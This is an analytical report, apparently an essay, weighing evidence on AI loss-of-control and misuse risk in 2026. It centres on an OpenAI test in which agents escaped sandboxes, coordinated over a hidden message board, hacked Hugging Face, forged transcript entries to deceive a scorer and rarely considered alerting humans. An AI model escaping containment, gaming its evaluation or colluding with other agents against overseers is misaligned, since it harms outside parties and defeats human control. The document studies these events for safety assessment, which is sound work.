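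A company that found a few unauthorised agents on its own computers in March could therefore probably have removed them. This conclusion doesn't cover a company that fails to look, or one that finds suspicious activity but is slow to act because its agents are doing valuable work. METR's standard is an active investigation and a high-priority effort, and people would have to notice something before starting either.

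The assessment also depended on the companies' voluntary cooperation, and any of them could have withdrawn without METR telling the public. They could redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned this explicitly only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with companies affected its decisions, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. However, the companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier arrangements.

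All these pressures would tend to make the report more favorable to the companies. They give us little reason to doubt its finding that small rogue deployments were plausible, which was unwelcome to the companies. They are a bigger reason to doubt that the companies could have shut down a larger deployment, as the report also found, although METR stands by both findings.

The report's age is a bigger problem. METR made its assessment between 16 February and 16 March, before GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models involved in the summer's incidents. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but had apparently not published a second report by early December. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR began to receive employee-like access at one of the four companies in October and will publish the results. In November Kinniment and colleagues found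 that models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. But they tested public models and did not reassess whether a company could stop a rogue deployment.

### Harm that nobody could undo

There is much less evidence about what agents could do after surviving a determined response, because no one could safely run a realistic test. Agents that ran on rented servers and paid for them with small cryptocurrency earnings might be an expensive nuisance for years without threatening humanity, like a computer virus that nobody manages to eradicate. To cause an existential catastrophe, they would have to kill nearly everyone or gain lasting control over things people need to survive.

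Survival would still matter because agents too weak to do irreversible harm this year might get hold of a better model next year. But their danger would then depend on future systems, and we can't tell from present evidence how well people would have prepared by then.

### The two international reports

The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, had guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Its loss-of-control section also considers means, motive and opportunity, but calls them capabilities, propensity and deployment environment. Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but "not at levels that would enable loss of control". An AI system would need to combine several abilities, such as evading oversight and carrying out long plans, over an extended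 period in the real world. Models had shown only simple versions of these abilities in laboratories, and usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

The Singapore Consensus followed in July, after a May conference with more than 100 participants from 13 countries. It also describes current capabilities as insufficient for a loss of control, but it cites the *International AI Safety Report* for this claim, so it adds little independent support. It also cites newer experiments on autonomous replication and resistance to shutdown, which it presents as evidence about particular abilities, not as evidence that today's systems could escape for good.

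Part of the reasoning behind the February judgement is now out of date. Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents reliably failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. Agents could then reliably complete some programming tasks that take people about half an hour, but they have since completed software projects that would take people weeks. The conclusion may still be right, because an agent that can finish a long programming project may be poor at hiding from people who are looking for it. But the conclusion now has to rest mainly on agents' weaknesses in stealth and strategy, and the best evidence of these dates from the spring.

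### What the companies report

Companies publish their own assessments, which cover newer models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out that Anthropic had rated this risk as very low in February. The new rating does not contradict the international reports, but the risk is rising.

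Anthropic's argument is a series of claims, each with a rough probability in words. It considers its models unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and very unlikely to have severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects their behaviour widely. Four arguments support the second claim: experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the particular training that the new models received, and tests of their alignment. Individually, these arguments show only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

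Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason. Anthropic says that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If so, its tests of the new models are less reliable, and its experience with earlier models is less reassuring, since those models may have recognised tests too. Because both kinds of evidence could fail for this reason, the case for moving from "unlikely" to "very unlikely" is weaker than it looks.

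Anthropic is also less confident in its safeguards. It thinks they would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if undiscovered misalignment of this kind did exist, so its case depends mostly on there being no such misalignment.

Outside reviews of such reports have been mixed. Anthropic argued in February that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company had not adequately supported this. METR saw a private version of the August report and extensive other non-public data. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

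The misalignment section, which matters more for loss of control, received a lighter check. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

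Newer models have made this kind of assessment harder. OpenAI's November system card (a safety document) for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI risk researcher Cotra (2026) argues that there is still no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has made a model safer or only better at those tests. Cotra thinks it is hard to say with confidence how large the risk could be, even over a period of months.

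### Concerns about unreleased models

Some people inside the companies are more worried than the published reports suggest. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, reports that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios about unreleased models that are far more powerful than the public ones and have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely.

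An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility starts in training, and that it may slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Anthropic had already delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

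The employees' account is hard to weigh. They know more about these models than any outsider, and in the replies Axios quotes, neither company denies that the models are hard to control. But Axios gives no measurements, and "difficult to contain" could mean anything from an agent that keeps exceeding its permissions to one that its operators struggle to stop. METR distinguishes between starting a rogue deployment and defending one, and a model that escapes a test environment may still be easy to shut down.

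Even so, the report weakens any reassurance based on models from the spring or summer. It also suggests that keeping a dangerous model inside the company is only a partial solution. Doing so prevents the public from misusing the model, but the model would still be working close to its own weights and a very large amount of computing power.

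## What did the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident show?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to, and OpenAI took more than a week to realise what they had done. OpenAI later let outside investigators read the agents' written reasoning, so the public knows more than usual about the case. That spring, METR had judged that agents could start a small rogue deployment but could not keep a large one going against a determined response. The incident is the closest thing yet to a real test of that judgement.

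### A test that many agents could not pass

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task names a flaw in a piece of software, and the agent must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, virtual computers that were supposed to cut them off from the internet and from one another. The agents could still install software packages from a service inside OpenAI's network, and they escaped the sandboxes through that service.

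OpenAI wanted to measure the most that the models could do, so it left off some of the safeguards that its public models have. It tested several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, but about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The company had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

Many of the tasks were impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) cites an estimate by the test's creators that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the named flaw. This was unintentional, as it is often hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is exploitable. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. These made up 22% of the test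 but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. An agent with an impossible task could pass only by cheating, and some agents had enough computing budget to keep trying for days.

### From a missing file to a break-in

The behaviour had started two months earlier, in training, and OpenAI traces it to routine office work. On 8 May an agent needed online files to fill in a spreadsheet but could not reach them. It tried to get onto the internet through the package service, failed, and left a stray file there. Four days later another agent that was missing a file left a note in the service asking other agents to upload it. Others soon found these notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. By 26 May agents had used what they learned there to reach the internet.

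An internal OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A week later the agents' activity overloaded and crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board. The company also fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

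The agents had a new board and another route to the internet within about a day. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face account credentials exposed on the public internet. Over the next three days, agents used these and flaws they discovered in Hugging Face's software to get into the company's internal systems. They ran their own commands on 41 of its servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data.

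### How the two companies found and stopped it

Hugging Face detected the intruders, locked them out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruders had affected OpenAI's data. By then OpenAI's agents were attacking its own network, and on 19 July they gained full control of a research cluster. An alert that day led OpenAI's staff to the agents. On 20 July the staff found credentials in the agents' files, and Hugging Face recognised the credentials as stolen.

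Within hours, OpenAI staff had removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled the parts of the package service that served as the message board. By 23 July the company had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July it found one more version to shut down.

The incident fits METR's spring judgement fairly well. In early July, people cleaned up the damage they could see without understanding what they were dealing with, and the agents were back within days. Once the company knew what was happening and made it a priority to stop the agents, it succeeded.

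The damage was limited. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered its public models, datasets or software. The only customer content they reached was five datasets, apparently related to hacking tests, according to *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* by the security company Recorded Future. OpenAI reported no effect on its products or customer data. It paused some of its training, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

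### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its models were responsible. It described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test and said that they had broken in to steal the solutions. Its statement that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity was true but left out the alert of 27 June and everything that had happened in May. A week later it added that agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts on other services. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reported that OpenAI revealed at a security conference in early August that agents had spent weeks exploiting its test systems before the break-in.

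In its full account, published on 26 August, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and acknowledged that some early signals should have prompted an earlier response. It also reported two experiments it ran afterwards. The first showed that giving the models ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could cut their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. In the second, OpenAI ran its current monitors on the agents' recorded reasoning and found that the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

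Both results are encouraging because they suggest existing safeguards can work when a company turns them on. But OpenAI tested the monitors after it knew what to look for and had improved its monitoring of this kind of behaviour. An earlier alert also might not have been enough, since the staff who received the June alert decided to let the agents continue.

### What METR found about the agents' cooperation and aims

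Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and the message board. They found that roughly 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how they would be scored, not to steal answers. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how the test generated its flags, so any of them could have submitted the right one. But they had also read the research paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They spent most of their effort trying to fool this scorer. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed on the first evening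 and gained nothing from the attack.

This makes the behaviour more worrying than the July disclosure suggested. Looking up the answers is a familiar way to cheat, but these agents were also tampering with the record that others would use to judge them. They developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and METR found faked entries in at least 96 transcripts. All the fakes it found were small, obvious trials meant for an automated scorer, but a method that can fool a scorer might also fool a person who relies on the same transcript.

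The agents cooperated closely, if sometimes clumsily. They divided up the work, set up mailboxes, and began signing messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally impersonated another. One agent with a large budget sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. It had others recruit agents that were almost out of budget to take part in experiments likely to ruin their chances of passing. Many agreed because the results would help the group.

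The finding that agents seldom carry aims from one task to the next is less reassuring here, because later agents could pick up an aim from the board without any single agent keeping it for long. The agent that started the main board handed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a larger budget, and the project continued. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access.

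Agents often wrote that hacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some wrote that it was unethical, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. A few refused to take part. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

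The agents did respect some limits. One proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another objected that this would manipulate a real person, and the first dropped the idea. The Astral Codex Ten post *The Hugging Face Incident* asks whether the agents would have manipulated Hugging Face's staff if that had been the easiest way to get the answers. This exchange is some evidence that they might have held back, but it is only one case, and the agents had other ways to get access.

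METR's findings have limits too. OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered, and METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, which did not include how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* pointed out that the investigation was never meant to be a full search for root causes. The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and taking the agents' side, and could not rule out that it had misled them. I therefore trust the counts of agents and messages more than the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people.

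<br>

### The UN panel's reading

On 21 September, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts, published a brief on the incident. In the panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio says that three conditions researchers had long warned about had now come together in a real system: an AI system had a goal that nobody intended, it was able to pursue that goal, and its surroundings let it do so. The goal was to get a passing score by deceiving the scorer. The system could find unknown flaws and pool the work of hundreds of agents. It ran in a leaky sandbox without the usual monitors, and the company let the run continue after an alert.

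The UN Scientific Panel on AI accepts that the immediate lesson of the incident is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. It is more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, and its summary, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, gives no estimate of the probability or timing of one. But the panel does not take this uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control.

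The panel also concludes that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling", which is a broader claim than this incident supports. The agents defeated the sandbox, but the monitors that OpenAI thinks would have caught them were not running.

### The reply: corporate negligence

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject the panel's view that the incident showed misalignment. They argue that the system did what its makers had built it to do. In their account, OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal, left them no legitimate way to reach it and enforced few rules, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They say that calling this misalignment makes a company's misconduct look like a technical mystery and shifts the blame to the model. They would rather rely on legal liability, which does not require settling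 whether AI might one day destroy humanity.

They also object to treating the agents' messages as the thoughts of independent minds. A language model produces text that is plausible given its training and input, so an agent that writes about sacrificing itself for the group may not care about the group. This is a fair warning about the more colourful passages in the transcripts, but it matters less for the central facts, because the break-in left traces on Hugging Face's servers regardless of what the agents wrote.

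The panel's independence is also disputed. In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, had already questioned how the panel secures it. In September, the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest after a newspaper investigated the panel's ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*. These are reasons to examine the panel's interpretation closely, but the facts it interprets come from the two companies and METR.

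### Do the two readings exclude each other?

The attack on Hugging Face depended on both the agents' behaviour and OpenAI's failures, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other. Even with OpenAI just as careless, Hugging Face would have been safe if the agents had stopped and reported that their tasks were impossible. It would probably also have been safe if OpenAI had ended the run on 27 June and found out what the agents were doing before starting another, even if they had been just as determined to cheat.

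OpenAI's training seems to have rewarded cheating. The company found that agents probed forbidden parts of their surroundings more and more often during a training run that contributed to the main model. But the instructions allowed agents to exploit only the named flaw, and agents wrote at length about getting around that rule. The claim that the system did what its makers built it to do therefore confuses what OpenAI rewarded with what it asked for. Misalignment means pursuing goals that developers or users did not intend, and a company can cause it through poor training and be to blame for it.

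The two sides disagree mainly about what to expect from a careful company. If negligence was the whole problem, ordinary diligence should prevent a repeat. But the agents got out through flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker had known about, which suggests that agents could also escape a careful company's sandbox. Such a company would be much less likely to miss two months of warnings, however. The incident therefore supports Tucker and colleagues' explanation of why the agents got so far, and the panel's explanation of why they tried to get out at all.

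Even under liability law, a court would need to know what a company's agents were likely to do before it could decide whether the company took reasonable care. After July 2026, a company that runs thousands of persistent agents on impossible tasks can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen trouble.

### Similar incidents at other companies

Besides the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and the *Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had documented dozens of other incidents, across all the major AI companies, in which agents acted against their developers' intentions. Tucker and colleagues see these disclosures as companies hyping their products by advertising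 that they cannot test them safely. Even if that is part of the motive, the break-ins happened, and it is hard to blame them all on one company's faulty model.

In Anthropic's four cases, the models thought they were in a simulation and discounted signs that they weren't, whereas OpenAI's agents knew that Hugging Face was a real company. METR saw no agent conclude that attacking the company was part of the task. OpenAI's case is therefore stronger evidence that an agent will knowingly harm outsiders to get a good score.

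The cases also differ on concealment. Anthropic found none, whereas OpenAI's agents faked parts of their transcripts and often reasoned about getting past automated security checks. The agents seldom wrote about hiding from people, although one described a malicious code change on Hugging Face in harmless-sounding terms.

Missing safeguards also contributed. Anthropic's models already had internet access, so they did not have to break out. That access was a mistake in the four cases and deliberate in the UK AI Security Institute's test of a model without its usual safeguards. OpenAI had tried to block internet access, but its agents broke through, and it had not turned on the filters and monitors that might have stopped them after that. Both companies were asking a model to hack while relying on a barrier that was missing or weaker than they thought.

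### What would have made it a catastrophe?

The agents did little damage partly because they were looking for information about a test, and wrecking Hugging Face would not have provided any. One agent had a key that would have let it reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines, but it decided on ethical grounds not to use the key that way.

The harm could have been catastrophic only if the agents had had a different aim or a much more sensitive target. Many organisations run models and code that they download from Hugging Face, so agents that tampered with those files could have spread an attack far beyond one company. That attack would have been a global catastrophe only if it had disabled services people need to survive, such as power or medical care, in many countries and for longer than they could cope. The incident shows that agents can get deep into a technology company within three days,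 but it is much weaker evidence about whether they could do the same to thousands of better-defended organisations at once.

To cause an existential catastrophe, the agents would also have had to outlast the response to the attack. Samuel Hammond, cited by Astral Codex Ten, distinguishes an AI that misbehaves from a "rogue AI" that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. OpenAI's agents misbehaved but were not rogue in this sense. They still depended on runs that OpenAI had started, and when many of those runs ended at once early on 12 July, apparently for an unrelated reason, the attack lost all its main coordinators and faded. Some agents had also volunteered to end their own runs for an experiment, which systems determined to survive would be unlikely to do.

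To threaten humanity, such agents would have needed copies of their own weights, computers that nobody could find and switch off, and a way to kill or permanently subdue anyone trying to stop them. Nothing in the incident suggests that they were close to having all of these. *'Warning shots' for AI*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reasonably warns that we cannot count on later incidents being as harmless. The message board should worry people most, because it allowed one group of agents to continue another's work. The notes agents left in July were about fooling a scorer, but notes on how to copy a model's weights could have passed to later, more capable agents in the same way.

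## Can AI with little autonomy still contribute to an existential catastrophe?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face chose their own target, but a system with no aims of its own can still help a person harm a target that the person chooses. Ordinary use of AI might also do harm that nobody intends, by slowly weakening the institutions people rely on in a crisis. On present evidence, misuse could plausibly contribute to a global catastrophe, but nobody has shown that it could lead to an existential one. There are arguments that the slow weakening of institutions could lead to an existential catastrophe, but much less evidence supports them.

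### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The usual worry about biological misuse is that a language model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. Researchers use "uplift" to mean the ability someone gains from an AI system beyond what other available means would give them. Models already beat experts on written tests about laboratory methods, but a good written answer doesn't help someone who can't carry it out.

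Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory biology in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people around Boston, none with more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone in a laboratory, without instruction in the techniques, on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus not known to cause disease. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

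Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the main outcome, so AI made no detectable difference there. It may have helped with parts of the work. In the AI group 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the internet group, and the AI group had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which ranges from a small hindrance to more than a doubling. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because it is easier to copy a manual skill from a video than from a description.

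So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The age of the models matters more. The mid-2025 models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and wrong materials for one of the core tasks, and later models may make such mistakes less often. Participants also had only four hours of training in using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. On the other hand, they supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. The trial is decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not enable novices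 to do a virologist's work, but it can't show how much the models of late 2026 help people who already have some training.

### Newer models and more skilled users

Language models seem to help more with computer work than with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, describes a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based tasks in which novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. The review also suggests that people with a basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. If so, people with a degree and access to a laboratory are the greater concern, and a trial of novices would understate the danger.

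Developers have run smaller trials on newer models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares the company's model with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, in a trial where novices wrote a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. It concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. The sample was small, one result was an extreme outlier and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, so it would be safer to conclude only that the trial did not show uplift.

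Comparing a new model with an existing one also has a weakness that grows over time. It measures how much one release adds to what people can already get, which is often very little, but small increases compound. If each of ten successive models made an attacker 10% more likely to succeed than the model before, success would be about 2.6 times as likely with the tenth model as it was before the first.

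Anthropic sorts its models by two levels of chemical and biological ability, CB-1 for help with making known weapons and CB-2 for help with making new ones. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* explains that a model would reach CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it to replace the extremely specialised expertise needed to design and deploy a new weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, because its failures limit how far it can stand in for scarce experts. Anthropic called the same judgement "much less clear" for the earlier Claude Mythos 5 than for previous models, and thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

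In November Anthropic again decided that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model for up to 16 hours. In a scenario about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants thought they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model tended to overrate the novelty of ideas and to cite research that was only superficially relevant. METR found the same weakness in judgement when it asked models to design tests, and this weakness currently gives people considerable protection.

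It is unclear how long that protection will last. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but doubts that tests like this would catch a sudden improvement in advance, and would like to know what score would have changed the decision. MCNAIR points out that the assessment of Mythos 5.1 depended on tests that take a lot of human work. MCNAIR knew of no automated test for CB-2 that Anthropic had added since May.

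Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, as CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reported in September. But it could not tell whether the research was legitimate, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026). These cases are therefore weak evidence that anyone was building a weapon, but better evidence that a filter will struggle to separate dangerous experts from ordinary ones, since both can ask the same questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company first released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked for this reason. It also cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or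 chemical weapons programmes. A state programme already has laboratories and trained staff, so it avoids most of the obstacles that stopped Hong and colleagues' novices.

### Would a biological attack be existential?

The difference between CB-1 and CB-2 matters a lot here. Someone who used a CB-1 model to reconstruct a known pathogen could cause a terrible pandemic, but humanity recovered from the 1918 influenza. Doctors and governments also know something about how known pathogens spread, and often how to treat or prevent the diseases they cause. A CB-1 model might therefore contribute to a global catastrophe, but it is hard to see how it would contribute to an existential one.

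A new pathogen could in principle be much worse than anything in nature. But to cause human extinction, it would have to reach almost everyone, including people on remote islands, and kill nearly all of them, even after governments closed borders and survivors began to hide. If it didn't cause extinction, it would have to leave survivors too few or too scattered to rebuild in order to prevent recovery. Nobody has shown that a present AI model could help anyone make such a pathogen, and Anthropic's teams were a long way from a feasible design for something far less ambitious.

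The attacker would also have to want this. A government that released an uncontrollable virus would kill its own citizens, though a virus could escape from its laboratory by accident. Few groups have sought mass death for its own sake. One that did, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, had money and trained scientists in the 1990s but still failed to make an effective biological weapon. A group like that, which has the motive but lacks practical expertise, is the most troubling potential user of a CB-2 model.

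In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics over the next hundred years at about one in 30. This estimate is a personal judgement and predates today's models, so it doesn't measure how much they add to the risk. The limited evidence suggests that they have somewhat raised the chance of a deliberate pandemic, and that even a successful attack would most likely cause a disaster from which humanity would recover.

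### Cyberattacks

AI has made a clearer difference to hacking, because the work takes place entirely on a computer and attackers know at once whether an attempt has worked. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability, so that they could use it to secure their own software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but a less clear practical gain in finding them. Greater skill at exploiting known flaws mostly shortens the time defenders have to repair them, while finding many new flaws gives attackers more places to break in.

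On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

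That is only moderately comforting, since many hospitals and water companies don't follow good security practice. When attacks were expensive, a small water company might have been safe because nobody thought it worth attacking, but cheap, persistent AI agents remove that protection.

Cyberattacks kill people mainly by stopping services they depend on. In a very bad case, simultaneous attacks on power, water and hospitals in many countries would damage enough equipment to keep services down for months. Large numbers of people could die, and it would be a global catastrophe. But engineers would start repairs on the first day, and even if an attack disabled every computer in the world, the survivors would still have the land, tools and knowledge to rebuild.

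A cyberattack could more plausibly cause an existential catastrophe by setting off a nuclear war. During a crisis, a government might find intruders in its early-warning network, conclude that an enemy was preparing to strike, and launch first. The size of this risk depends mostly on how nuclear-armed states protect their warning systems and interpret the information from them, and outsiders know little about either.

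### How open-weight models spread these abilities

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can block requests, watch for suspicious users and close accounts. It loses these controls when it releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. A user can run the model privately, remove its software filters and train it further until it stops refusing harmful requests. The developer can't recall the copies or fix safeguards that turn out to be weak.

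The best open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models in early December. The gap in hacking was larger, and Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October. On that estimate, an ability that first appeared in a restricted model in April would be available to anyone with suitable computers in October or November. The British agency saw attacks rise at roughly that time, although the rise began in September and the agency did not attribute it to any particular model.

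A developer can try to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model's training. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored only 33%, so the filtering removed only a small part of what one generation of general progress had added. Hacking is hard to filter out because it requires many of the same skills as ordinary programming. Filtering may work better for knowledge of how to modify a dangerous virus, which may be easier to separate from what most users want.

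Keeping a model closed therefore mostly gives defenders time, and the value of that time depends on how they use it. In six months, a software company can use the restricted model itself to find and repair many of the flaws in its software. Six months is very little time to build vaccine factories or equip hospitals for a new disease. The delay therefore protects people much better against hacking than against biological attack, and it doesn't limit what anyone can do in either case once it ends.

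### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

Misuse requires someone to intend harm, but in the arguments about slow erosion, even that isn't necessary. Most writing on existential risk from AI describes what Kasirzadeh calls a decisive catastrophe, a sudden event with one main cause. Kasirzadeh compares how such a catastrophe and an accumulative one would unfold.

In both the decisive and the accumulative case, a disturbance spreads through connected systems, grows and finally pushes society past a threshold. In the decisive case, the disturbance is a single misaligned superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human abilities. It reaches almost every important system at once, and each gain in resources makes it harder to stop. In the accumulative case, many ordinary AI systems each damage one part of society. For example, fabricated recordings might make voters distrust the news, while automated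 trading makes markets less stable. These problems then worsen one another. Distrust makes the public harder to organise in a financial crisis, and the crisis in turn deepens the distrust. As society loses its ability to correct itself, a shock it would once have absorbed can cause a collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance is everywhere and few people trust what they read. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments cannot cooperate and regional conflicts become larger wars. A healthier society might have recovered from a similar attack within a month or so.

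Whether damage accumulates depends on how quickly people repair it. Suppose that AI adds d points of damage to a society's institutions each year, and that the society repairs a fraction r of all existing damage each year. Damage will rise until the yearly repairs equal the yearly additions, which happens at

D = d / r

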